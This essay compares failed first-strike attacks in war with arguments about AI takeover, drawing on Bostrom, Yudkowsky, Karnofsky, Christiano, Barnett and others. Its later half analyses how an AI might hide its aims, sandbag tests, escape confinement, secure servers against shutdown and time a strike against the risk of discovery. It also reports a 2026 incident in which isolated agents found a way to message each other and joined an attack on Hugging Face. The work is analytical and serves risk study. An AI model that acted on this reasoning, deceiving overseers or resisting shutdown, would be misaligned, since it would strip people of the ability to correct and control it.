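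Fearon pointed out a problem with his own theory. If hidden strength were a common cause of war, a leader who met unexpected resistance in negotiations should conclude that the enemy was stronger than he had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, although leaders often changed their minds about an enemy's willingness to fight. He suggested that governments may disagree about relative power mainly because war is too complicated for them to analyze well. This explanation again depends on the limits of human reasoning, but those limits don't necessarily bias judgments in the attacker's favor.

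### The closing window

Fearon's other explanation applies even when nobody misjudges anything. If a state is losing ground to a rival, the rival might gladly promise to behave well later in return for peace now, but nobody can make it keep that promise once it is stronger. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. It gives the declining state a reason to fight soon, while it still has some hope of success.

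Suppose the two states divide a prize worth 1 every year, and each values a share next year at 90 percent of the same share this year. Holding the whole prize forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The declining state has a 35 percent chance of winning a war this year and a 15 percent chance in any later year. The winner keeps the whole prize forever, and fighting lowers the declining state's payoff by 1.

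If the declining state attacks now, it can expect 0.35 × 10 − 1 = 2.5. If it waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.15 × 10 − 1 = 0.5 to it, so the rising state can prevent war from then on by giving it 5 percent of the prize each year. Even if the rising state gives up the whole prize this year to avoid war, waiting is worth only 1 + (9 × 0.05) = 1.45 to the declining state. The declining state therefore does better to attack, although it expects to lose about two times in three.

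In general, the declining state gains by attacking when δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)². Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *c* is the damage the declining state would suffer from war, and δ is the weight it gives to next year, which was 0.9 in the example. The left side grows with the expected shift in power, so a state that expects a steep decline may attack even when war would do it great damage.

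Fearon argues that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. Germany in 1914 expected Russia to push harder in the Balkans as its army grew, and no Russian promise of restraint could have bound a later Russian government. Fearon thinks this made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he does not think it caused the war alone, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would give way.

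An effective first blow can undermine a peace even without a long-term shift in power. Let *f* be A's chance of winning if it attacks first and *s* its chance if B does, and let *a* and *b* be the harm war would do to A and B. A will keep the peace only if its share is more than *f* − *a*, and B only if A's share is less than *s* + *b*. When the advantage of going first, *f* − *s*, is larger than the combined harm, *a* + *b*, no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that this has often caused a war by itself, since the governments of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. But a belief that striking first gives an advantage, even if mistaken, leaves fewer settlements that both sides can trust.

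The closing-window explanation is easy to misapply because almost any failed attack can look like a reasoned gamble afterwards. Historians therefore need evidence from before the attack that the leaders knew the odds were poor. Leaders can also be wrong about their decline. The calculation above assumes that they know next year's odds, which are harder to estimate than today's.

### Failed attacks without biased leaders

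In a book first published in the early 1980s, Mearsheimer asked when one large army is deterred from attacking another. A government can try to win quickly by *blitzkrieg*, wear the enemy down by attrition, or seize some territory and then defend it. According to acTVism's *Origins of the War In Ukraine* (2026), deterrence fails when a state thinks a *blitzkrieg* will bring a quick and decisive victory, while a state that expects a long war of attrition is much more likely to hold back.

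According to Wikipedia's summary, *Conventional Deterrence* finds that most failures of deterrence occur when a state wrongly believes it can win quickly and with few losses. Sometimes that belief is right, as it was for Germany in May 1940 and Israel in June 1967. But if Mearsheimer is right, the wars historians study overrepresent optimistic military estimates, because states with pessimistic estimates don't attack.

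Attackers can look overconfident simply because leaders attack when their estimates of success are high. Suppose the true chance of a quick win is 30 percent in every dispute. Governments can't know this, and their estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 60 percent, so they are right on average. If leaders attack only when their estimate is above 50 percent, they attack in 100 out of 600 disputes. On average, these attackers expect a 55 percent chance of a quick win, but they get one in only 30 of the 100 wars. A historian who studied only those wars would conclude that leaders exaggerate their chances by 25 points, although the 600 estimates were unbiased.

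The leaders in this example still make a mistake, because they act on their own estimates without correcting them. Fearon says that a rational leader should distrust an estimate based only on what his own side knows. A leader who understood how inaccurate such estimates are would lower a high one before acting on it. Buyers at an auction face the same problem, since the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

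The example is also extreme because every dispute offers the same odds, so an estimate can be high only because of error. Suppose instead that half the disputes offer a 30 percent chance and half a 50 percent chance, and that estimates are spread evenly up to 30 percentage points either side of the true chance. Leaders now attack in one-sixth of the harder disputes and half of the easier ones. On average, they expect to win 62.5 percent of the time but actually win 45 percent. This gap is smaller than before, and attackers win somewhat more often than the 40 percent they would have won by attacking in every dispute. Better intelligence shrinks the gap further, but only perfect estimates would eliminate it.

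The gap also depends on how confident a leader must be before he attacks. In the first example, a leader with bad alternatives might attack whenever his estimate was above 20 percent. Such leaders would expect to win 40 percent of the time and would actually win 30 percent, a gap of only 10 points. If selection is the main cause of failed attacks, governments that could comfortably have stayed at peace should therefore be the most disappointed. The United States in 2026 fits this pattern better than Germany in 1914, but two cases are far too few to test it.

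Selection also happens inside a government. If five staffs each propose a plan and the leader picks the most promising, he will tend to pick the one its staff most overestimated. The chosen plan will therefore tend to disappoint, even if every staff is honest. An army that prefers offensives makes this worse by giving the leader more offensive plans to choose from.

### Cases that separate the explanations

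The explanations can all be partly true, but they make different predictions about who errs and whether experience helps.

| Explanation | Who errs | Direction of the error | Does experience correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | Attackers and defenders | Too hopeful | Slowly, since leaders fight few wars |
| Interests of armies | Officers who need an offensive plan | Too hopeful about attack | Only if the interests change |
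| Hidden strength | The side that lacks the facts | Either way | Yes, once fighting reveals the facts |
| Closing window | Possibly nobody | None | There is no error to correct |
| Selection | Those who attack, and those who wrongly hold back | Too hopeful among attackers, too gloomy among the rest | Only if leaders learn to mark down high estimates |

Japan's attack on the United States in December 1941 and Egypt's attack on Israel in October 1973 count against overconfidence as a general explanation. Mearsheimer calls them the two classic cases of states that went to war for political reasons while rating their military chances very low. The United States had cut off Japan's oil and the Japanese navy was living on reserves, so Japan's position would worsen if it waited. Egypt wanted to cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of land and restart diplomacy. It was in military trouble by the end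 of the war, but it recovered all of Sinai through the 1979 peace treaty. Both governments knew they could not conquer the enemy, although the Japanese were too hopeful that the Americans would tire of fighting and settle.

Germany in 1939–40 is the best evidence for selection. Hitler wanted to attack in the west in the autumn, but his generals resisted because they expected no decisive victory. They went ahead in May 1940, after the army had adopted a new plan to send its tanks through the Ardennes. The enemy and the leader were the same, and the biggest change was in the estimated chance of a decisive victory. The generals' earlier resistance also counts against the idea that officers always want to attack.

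Overconfidence and selection are the hardest explanations to tell apart, because both predict attackers who expect too much. If leaders are generally overconfident, those who decided not to attack would also have overrated their chances, but if selection explains the pattern, many of them would have underrated them. France and Britain may have underrated their chances in September 1939, when they declared war on Germany but did almost nothing while most of the German army was in Poland. Alfred Jodl, the German chief of operations, said at Nuremberg that only this inaction had saved Germany from collapse that year. He may have exaggerated, but historians rarely treat the episode as the same kind of military misjudgment as a failed attack.

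Leaders can also learn the wrong lesson from easy victories, crediting their own methods when they had really picked a weak target. Russia won a five-day war against Georgia in 2008 and took Crimea in 2014 with almost no fighting, and American forces seized Venezuela's president a few weeks before the attack on Iran. This kind of mistake favors psychology over hidden strength as an explanation, because a leader who reasoned well would allow for the difference between targets. Nobody outside those governments knows how much the earlier successes influenced the later decisions.

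### The opposite error

Observers also fail to foresee quick collapses. In the spring of 1940 few people expected the French army, which had held out for four years in the previous war, to be beaten in six weeks. RSIS (2023) notes that Britain, France and the Soviet Union underestimated Germany in the Second World War, and argues that overconfidence affects defenders as well as attackers. In August 2021 American officials reportedly thought Kabul might fall within 90 days, and the Taliban entered it a few days later. In late 2024 Syrian rebels took Damascus eleven days after starting an offensive that few people had expected to threaten the government.

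Afghanistan and Syria are evidence that forecasters can underestimate the chance of collapse as well as overestimate it, although neither government fell to a first blow. Both had been fighting for many years and had lost much of their foreign support. An army's willingness to go on fighting is hard to judge from outside, and it may depend on whether each soldier thinks the others will fight. If so, a small defeat can make little difference or bring down the whole army.

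Pessimism can cause wars too. In his lecture notes *What Were They Thinking?*, Van Evera (2018) points out that a state may attack because it wrongly doubts that it can defend itself. Such a state believes its window is closing when its position isn't declining. Van Evera adds that misperception sometimes prevents a war, because a state that underestimates the danger it is in does not strike first.

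RSIS quotes Van Evera's conclusion that before every major war since 1740, someone overestimated his own side's relative strength. This finding is limited because it covers only wars. If false optimism was equally common before crises that ended peacefully, it does not explain why other crises led to war. Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* raises the related problem that after a war, researchers often infer how optimistic leaders had been when they already know who lost.

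A list of failed knockout blows doesn't show how often such blows fail. The Strategy Bridge bases its case on Germany in 1914, Japan in 1941 and the United States in Iraq in 2003. Those three failures could come from four attempts or from forty, and failures are easier to remember than successes. The three attacks also failed in different ways, since the Americans took Baghdad quickly and ran into trouble only afterwards.

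Even a complete count would show only how often attacks fail, not whether leaders had misjudged their chances. As Friedman observes, a general who gives himself a 70 percent chance and loses may have misjudged the odds or been unlucky. To tell which, researchers would need many estimates that governments wrote down before deciding, including those that persuaded them not to attack. Governments rarely put such judgments into numbers, and they keep the most important ones secret.

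## AI takeover by one blow or by degrees

An AI takeover, in which AI systems would gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, has never happened, so nobody can check predictions of one against events, as historians can check a government's war plan against the war that followed. People who write about it reason from what a very capable system could do and would have reason to do. Some expect a knockout blow, while others expect humans to lose control gradually, over years or decades, possibly without any fighting.

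### Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known argument that AI could take over in a single blow in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines that would far surpass people at almost all intellectual work. He asks whether one AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. He thinks whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably have such an advantage, and that the system might use it against its own makers.

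The argument depends on how long a system takes to get from human level to superintelligence, compared with how far the leading project is ahead of the next. For six military and space technologies of the Cold War, Bostrom puts the gap between the superpowers at between one month, for putting a man in space, and five years, for missiles with several warheads. If an AI made the jump in days or weeks, it would probably finish before its nearest rival had begun. If the jump took decades, several projects would be making it at the same time, with none far ahead.

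For the cases in between, the result depends on whether progress speeds up. In one of Bostrom's models, researchers double a system's capacity every 18 months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. From then on,

d*I*/d*t* = *k*(*c* + *I*)*I*

where *I* is the system's capacity, *c* is the researchers' constant effort, *k* sets the pace, and *I* starts equal to *c*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capacity has grown a thousandfold just before month 18, when the formula goes to infinity and physical limits would have to take over. A rival on the same course but one month behind would by then have grown only about 25-fold, so a lead of one month would have become a fortyfold lead in capacity. Bostrom offers the model only as an illustration. He concedes that nobody knows how hard it would be to keep improving such a system.

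*Superintelligence 8*, a chapter summary from an online reading group, divides Bostrom's takeover scenario into four phases. Researchers first build a system that can help improve itself. The system then becomes the main force in its own improvement, and its abilities grow explosively. In the third phase it prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to cooperate and, if it has to, escaping from confinement. Finally it acts openly, perhaps beginning with a strike that kills the humans who could oppose it.

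The strike might use a weapon that the system had secretly designed and spread, so that it took effect everywhere at once. But Bostrom does not think a strike is essential. A system that was certain nobody could interfere might ignore people and destroy their habitat with its construction projects. He also mentions slower routes to power through politics and financial markets, but thinks a system that could build its own machinery might not need them.

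This argument depends partly on Bostrom's definitions. He lists six important skills, including strategy, hacking and technological research, and says that a system has a "superpower" in one of them only if it substantially exceeds the rest of civilization combined. A system with several superpowers would win almost by definition, so the claim that needs defending is that some system would get that far ahead.

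The computer scientist Ernest Davis, quoted in the same summary, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a similar gain in power. Bostrom pointed out that a fairly small improvement in the brain gave humans control of the planet. Davis replies that the much larger improvements before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom could answer that humans crossed a threshold because they could pass on knowledge and add to it. That explains why humans gained control, but it leaves open whether there is another threshold above human intelligence.

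In the discussion below Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was also skeptical of part of the argument. Participants were discussing whether a team with a billion-dollar budget could outcompete the world by becoming 10,000 times as productive. Christiano noted that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. He agreed that a very fast gain could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took others by surprise, but short of that he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant made what amounts to a center-of-gravity argument, objecting that the team would not have to outproduce everyone if it could control a well-chosen part of the world, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere.

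### Yudkowsky's sudden end and Sable's long campaign

In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism posted on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2022) describes a more extreme blow. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a sufficiently capable system with an ordinary connection to the outside world could soon do without human infrastructure. He writes that losing a conflict with it would be at least as deadly as if everyone on Earth fell "over dead within the same second". He describes a possible method but calls it a lower bound, because a more capable system would presumably find a better one.

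Such a blow would leave no war to fight, because it would reach everything the defenders had. Clausewitz thought a single decision could end a war under that condition. The killing itself would take one second, but the system would first have to design its weapon, get it made and spread it around the world without anyone noticing. *AGI Ruin* does not estimate how long that would take.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the danger to what he calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, and they can still do so with AI systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. If the first system able to kill everyone has the wrong aims, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

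In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It compares humanity facing a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Three of its chapters tell the story of a fictional AI called Sable, whose takeover is much slower than the one imagined in 2022. According to *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), Sable steals a copy of itself, runs it unmonitored and starts a pandemic. It improves itself into a true superintelligence only afterwards, then invents self-replicating machinery and takes over the planet.

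The plague alone lasts for years, and nobody suspects that an AI caused it. Sable's first attack hurts an opponent who is still stronger, and the decisive step comes later, so the story is closer to a long secret campaign than to a single blow. Two of the leading advocates of the sudden view therefore wrote a detailed example that takes years. This doesn't contradict the earlier argument, because Sable starts out much weaker than the system in *AGI Ruin* and the story is meant only to make the threat concrete.

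### Why a system would wait

A secret takeover of this kind depends on the AI hiding its aims until it can win. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating and attacks the "treacherous turn". The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The system can plan ahead, and its aims conflict with those of the people who run it.
2. It can predict that they would retrain it or shut it down if they knew.
3. While it is weak, it therefore serves its own aims best by behaving as they wish.
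4. As it becomes more capable or more widely used, its chance of winning an open conflict rises.
5. Once waiting no longer improves its prospects, it acts, and it gives no warning because a warning would help the other side.

An AI can have "aims" here without having feelings. Kraus explains that Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI wants something in the way a chess program wants to win when it defends its pieces and sets traps.

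If the reasoning is right, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of safety, because friendly and hostile systems would both behave well. Bostrom adds that a hostile system might deliberately fail some tests to hide how capable it had become. But the reasoning does not imply that every well-behaved system is hiding something. The reasoning depends on its first step, and Kraus points out that developers, unlike natural selection, can pause training, test a system and change it.

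Writers often shorten the last step to the claim that an AI would strike only when it was sure to win. This is true only if it can afford to wait. Let *p* be its chance of success today and *p*′ its chance a year from now, and let *h* be the chance that people discover or replace it in the meantime. If failure and discovery are equally bad for it, and doing nothing gains it nothing, the system should wait another year only when

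(1 − *h*)*p*′ > *p*

Suppose the AI has a 20 percent chance of winning if it strikes today and would have a 60 percent chance next year, and that *h* is 30 percent. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 60 = 42 percent, so it waits. If another year would then raise its chance only to 70 percent, waiting again is worth 0.7 × 70 = 49 percent, less than the 60 percent it has by striking immediately. It therefore strikes, despite a 40 percent chance of losing.

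The disagreement about how patient an AI would be is largely about *h*. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that a system that might never die could spend years or decades gathering resources and influence. His argument assumes that *h* is close to zero. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon has a closing window, like the German General Staff in 1914. An AI's rivals might also soon catch up, since according to Yudkowsky, five other groups would be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. Monitoring also raises *h*, and Kraus suggests using cheap AI models to check a more advanced system's outputs and messages for signs of malice. But Bostrom notes that a system might not mind being replaced if it expected its successor to have the same aims.

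### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thinks AI systems could defeat humanity even if none of them was much more capable than a skilled person. He sets aside whether they would want to, assumes that they all cooperate against people, and asks who would win.

Karnofsky's estimate starts from the fact that training an AI model takes far more computing power than running it. If developers build a system around 2036 that can do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer, he calculates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more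 copies on each computer, so their number might reach billions.

Because people could still switch off the computers, Karnofsky thinks the AIs would first need property and servers that were safe from shutdown. They might get these by recruiting or threatening human allies, or by deceiving the companies that ran them. From there they could build enough force to overpower the world's armies. He compares the AIs to people before a revolution, who mostly avoid hopeless isolated uprisings until they see a chance to act together. He expects some warning signs, but doubts they would be enough to prevent the attack.

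In Karnofsky's argument, the AIs win by having more workers and resources than their opponents, which in military terms is a claim about reserves. They need no decisive first strike and no technology that people cannot imagine, but AIs from different companies and countries must take the same side. Karnofsky says that a balance of power among AI owners would not help if the AIs coordinated with one another. That is true, but his argument assumes this coordination from the start. If many of the AIs sided with people, their numbers would help humanity.

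The AIs might also have many people on their side. In the comments on Grace's post, one person cited Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others replied that these conquests had depended heavily on disease and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, answered that an AI could find allies too. A takeover might then look like a war between human factions, with an AI advising one of them and ending up in charge.

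### Losing control by degrees

Christiano set out his own account in a 2019 essay, *What Failure Looks Like*. It begins with institutions using AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A company can measure its profits and a police force its reported crimes, but neither number is quite what people care about. As the systems get better at improving the numbers, the numbers diverge further from what people want. Officials try to correct this with new measures, but the systems learn to satisfy those too. People gradually lose the ability to understand what is going on, let alone change it.

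In the second part of the essay, some systems come to seek influence because training rewarded it, and they behave well as long as that helps them keep it. Christiano's slow loss of control could then become abrupt if a war or natural disaster set off a chain of failures in which many of these systems stopped cooperating at about the same time. They would not need a common plan, because each would be reacting to the same crisis.

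*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence without hostile AI or an attack of any kind. In its account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work more cheaply, those institutions can neglect people without harming themselves, and voting and consumer choice become much less effective. These effects reinforce one another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, has more reason to listen to them than to its citizens, and may change the law in the companies' favour.

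Competition drives this process. A firm that keeps human managers when its rivals have replaced theirs may go out of business, so even a firm that sees the danger may be unable to stop alone. The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the loss would be permanent. People who no longer work could still own shares and vote, and a government could tax AI to support them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that such rights are worth little if the officials, police and soldiers who enforce them no longer depend on the public.

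### Barnett's case for trade and law

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett questions whether AIs would seize power by force. In an outline he posted for comment, he accepts that some AIs may have aims that differ from ours and hide them while weak. But he expects them to get what they want by trading and compromising within a system of laws, much as people do. Humans might end up with little power compared with the AIs, yet keep their legal rights and a good deal of wealth.

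Barnett argues first that no single AI is likely to get far enough ahead to take over. Wealth, company revenue and national power are all unequally distributed, but one owner, firm or state rarely has more than 80 percent of the total. He also argues that even an AI that could take over might do better not to. War destroys resources and the AI might lose, and AIs would gain little from defeating people if those people were too weak to threaten them. He put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in the next 50 years at perhaps 10 percent.

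The second argument is essentially James Fearon's puzzle about why states fight, and Barnett's critics replied with something like Fearon's commitment problem. Suppose AIs could own property but not vote, and acquired more than 95 percent of the world's capital within a few years. Governments would be tempted to tax or seize it, and the AIs could not rely on a government's promise not to. The AIs might decide to use their advantage while they had it. Barnett agreed that this was a real difficulty, more serious than the other arguments for a violent takeover. He proposed designing institutions that could adapt, and giving AIs legal rights so that they had less reason to revolt.

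Another critic thought Barnett had exaggerated how much an AI would lose by going to war. An AI that hoped to use the resources of the solar system might consider fifty years of rebuilding on Earth trivial. Whether Barnett is right therefore depends on how ambitious the AIs are, as well as how evenly power is spread among them.

### How the accounts differ

| Account | What the AIs must destroy or capture | How long it takes | Do people notice? | Can people recover? |
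|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single strike | Everyone able to resist | Secret preparation of unknown length, then a sudden attack | Not in time | No |
| Sable's campaign | A copy of itself and access to laboratories, then the planet | Years | They notice the plague but not its cause | Possibly, until Sable becomes superintelligent |
| Force of numbers | Servers safe from shutdown, then the means to overpower armies | Not specified | Some warning signs | Possibly, until the AIs have secure bases |
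| Slow loss of control | Nothing at first, though influence-seeking systems may later seize control | Probably years, perhaps with a sudden end | In part, but they understand less and less | Less and less easily |
| Gradual disempowerment | Nothing, since institutions stop needing people | Years or decades | Often, but few can afford to stop alone | Eventually not |
| Trade and law | Nothing, since AIs earn or buy what they want | Probably decades | Yes | They may not need to |

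The sudden and gradual accounts differ less in total length than the labels "fast" and "slow" suggest. A strike that takes a second may need years of preparation, as long as some versions of the gradual process. The accounts differ more clearly in what people can see during those years. In the sudden accounts everything seems to be going well until the end, while in the gradual ones people fail to deal with visible problems.

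Noticing a problem helps only if somebody can act on it. Barnett expects power to shift slowly enough for people to see the harm and pull back. One of his critics mentioned climate change, which governments have known about for decades without stopping it.

None of the gradual accounts describes a strategy of exhaustion in Delbrück's sense, because nobody in them tries to make humanity so tired of fighting that it will settle. Barnett's account comes closest to describing a negotiated peace, but no war precedes it.

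Several of these accounts could also come true one after another. If companies and governments hand over more and more work to AI, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, AI systems would already be running much of what Sable had to steal. An AI that struck later would then have less to capture, and people would have fewer means of surviving the attack.

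## Do AI takeover arguments repeat the error?

Attackers have often expected too much of a first blow, so a skeptic may suspect that people who expect an AI to win with one are making the same mistake. Whether they are depends on why the earlier blows failed. Tired infantry helped ruin the German advance in 1914, a problem an AI would not have. But the French also had reserves that the Germans could not reach in time, and humanity may have similar reserves.

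### Who is making the forecast

Schlieffen and the Russian planners of 2022 were judging the chances of their own attacks. People who write about AI takeover belong to the side under threat. They have no offensive that they need a government to approve, so the interests that distort war plans cannot explain any mistake they make.

People who warn of AI takeover are in a position closer to that of the British officials who overestimated deaths from bombing in the 1930s. Nobody can test a takeover in advance either, and groups that study AI risk depend on donors who take it seriously, much as the Air Staff gained from fear of bombers. AI companies have mixed interests, since alarm invites regulation but also promotes their products as powerful. Forecasters have less reason than the British officials did to fear blame for too low a forecast, because nobody would be left to blame them after human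 extinction.

Selection can also make the danger look larger, because people who think takeover likely may write books about it, while people who think it unlikely usually write about something else. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, says that forecasters often put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0 to 10 percent. That is much lower than a reader of *AGI Ruin* would guess, though 10 percent would still be an enormous risk.

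But defenders sometimes underestimate their enemies, as France did in 1940 and Russia did in 1904. Even the British forecasts were wrong mainly about the weapons of their own day. Twenty years later, a few aircraft with nuclear bombs could have killed more than 600,000 people in an afternoon. Takeover forecasts could likewise be right about the danger but wrong about when it will arrive.

Most of the British error came from one number, the expected casualties per ton of bombs. Takeover arguments also depend on a few quantities, such as how fast an AI system could improve itself and how much of the economy it could run without people. Researchers can measure early versions of some of these, and doing so would settle more of the dispute than arguing about the temperament of the people who are worried.

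### Whether humanity has a center of gravity

Bombing seldom made governments surrender, but an AI that wanted people dead or helpless would not need them to. A takeover argument can therefore leave out Douhet's claim about surrender, which is the weaker half of his theory. Skeptics who cite London in 1940 or Tehran in 2026 as proof that people don't surrender are answering a claim that Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments don't depend on.

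But the claim about physical damage has to be much stronger. A government may give up after losing a tenth of its army, but an attacker who wants nobody left to resist has to reach almost everyone.

Vermeer's article describes a 2025 RAND study he did with an engineer and a mathematician. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would want to. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat.

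The team decided nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter, because there are so many people and they are so spread out. Disease came closer, but a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI would still have to deal with communities that had isolated themselves.

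In the climate scenario, ordinary warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred million tons of much stronger greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI could not do this in a single blow, because it would have to organize industrial-scale production and hide it from international monitors.

The hypothesis was therefore not quite upheld. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely hard to bring about but that the possibility is not absurd. The study also tells us little about takeover, which does not require extinction. By design, it excluded global catastrophes and the collapse of society. Yet 800,000 people scattered over the Earth without electricity or armies could hardly stop an AI from controlling the rest of the planet.

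Under Echevarria's test, an enemy has a center of gravity only if its parts depend closely on one another. The human species has none, because a fishing village can survive the destruction of a capital. Organized resistance depends much more than survival does on shared systems, such as power grids, communications and the software that armies and hospitals have in common. An attacker might therefore be able to stop people from acting together even if it had no way to kill everyone.

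Ukraine and Iran are evidence against even this, because both kept fighting after attacks on their leaders or command systems. But neither attacker could disable everything at once. Exercises in which a government or an army worked for weeks without its networks would better show how much people could still do.

### Whether intelligence removes friction

Some of the friction Clausewitz described comes from subordinates with their own interests, and an AI that worked through copies of itself might avoid much of that. It would still have to cope with bad weather, broken machines and unexpected moves by its opponents.

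Small risks add up over a long plan. Suppose a takeover needs ten independent steps, each with a 95 percent chance of success. The chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, so the plan fails about 40 percent of the time.

A capable planner would prepare alternatives. If every step has one independent fallback that also works 95 percent of the time, a step fails only when both attempts do, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent of the time. A ten-step plan then succeeds with probability 0.9975¹⁰, or about 97.5 percent.

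It is doubtful that the steps are independent in either calculation, because one fact may affect many of them. For example, if nobody is monitoring the system, nearly everything it tries becomes easier. If we don't assume independence, the chance that ten steps all succeed, when each has a 95 percent chance, could be anywhere from 50 to 95 percent. It is 95 percent if the steps always succeed or fail together, and 50 percent if no two steps ever fail in the same attempt.

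Whatever defeats the first attempt at a step may also defeat the fallback. Suppose half of first-attempt failures happen because people discover the plan, and no fallback works after that. Each step then fails about 2.6 percent of the time, and the plan's chance of success drops from 97.5 to about 77 percent. This is a serious problem for a plan that depends on secrecy. The number of steps is also arbitrary, so a skeptic can make a plan look weak by dividing it into more steps, and a believer can make it look strong by adding fallbacks.

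An incident in July 2026 provides some evidence about friction among AI systems. The AI company OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks on a computer. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, investigated what followed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

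About 95 percent of these agents ran on the same research model. Within days they had divided up the work, followed coordinators and made rules for sharing equipment. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

The agents also had a good deal of friction. One posted a message under another's name by accident, which set off an action nobody wanted. Some ignored requests to hold off. Another asked for objections to a risky proposal, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead. On 12 July many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running at the same time, and the investigators don't know why. These mistakes and accidents happened even though the agents seldom worked against one another. Later incidents may show whether more capable models make fewer such mistakes or keep making them because they attempt harder things.

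### Whether people can recover and the AI can do without them

The attack described in *AGI Ruin* leaves nobody alive to recover from it. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is more detailed. The leading AI spends months covering the land with factories and solar panels. In 2030 it secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons, activates the weapons all at once and sends drones to kill the survivors.

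Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the attacker several years of astonishing progress but leaves the defenders roughly where they started. He points out that even in the pessimistic version, people have cured cancer and aging by 2029. He thinks they would also have much better protection against disease.

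For example, he suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne infections by a factor of 4, immediate testing by a factor of 3 and stronger immunity by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would cut the spread 18-fold. One person with measles infects perhaps 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so this would be just about enough to stop even measles. The figures are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the effects don't overlap. An attacker that knew about the defenses would look for a weapon that got around them.

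Buterin argues that such defenses need not save everyone to deter an AI that already holds a powerful position. That AI would have a lot to lose, so a high chance of even partial failure would be enough. The argument resembles Barnett's case for trade and law, and both are weaker when the AI has little to lose.

The defenses would work only under three conditions:

- local authorities that the leading AI does not control are in charge of physical security;
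- the AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once;
- it does not control public information so completely that nobody tries to defend themselves.

Buterin is more hopeful than most security experts about the second condition, because developers with very capable AI could find the flaws in their own software before releasing it. To meet the third condition, he wants people to have their own AI systems to check what they are told. But he concedes that defense is unrealistic if one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. His disagreement with *AI 2027* is therefore largely about how far ahead the leading AI would be, which is also the main uncertainty in Bostrom's argument.

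The attacker also has to survive the attack. Vermeer lists four things an AI would have to do to cause extinction: adopt that objective, control the physical systems that do the killing, persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing, and keep operating without people once society had begun to collapse. An AI that struck early would find it hard to meet the last requirement.

An AI runs on processors that wear out, in buildings that need electricity and cooling. People operate the power stations, repair the lines and make the chips, using materials and machines from many countries. An AI that killed those people too soon would be like an army past its culminating point, with no way to replace its losses. Electricity would be the urgent problem, because a power grid needs constant attention. The chips would last longer. If a tenth of the working chips failed each year and the AI could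 make no more, over half would still work after six years.

Six years might be enough to build robots that could do the work, so an AI's dependence on people is a better argument against an early strike than a late one. In *AI 2027* the AI builds its factories before it kills anyone. People would almost certainly notice a large increase in robot factories, though they might welcome it as economic growth. A useful sign would be a company running a power station or a chip plant for a year without human labor. Until that is possible, an AI that killed everyone would probably destroy itself too.

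### Whom time favors

Germany attacked in 1914 partly because it expected Russia to grow stronger. An AI that expects to grow stronger itself has an incentive to wait until its chances are good. If it is patient, the record of failed opening attacks is a poor guide to its prospects, because many of the governments in that record attacked early, expecting their own chances to get worse.

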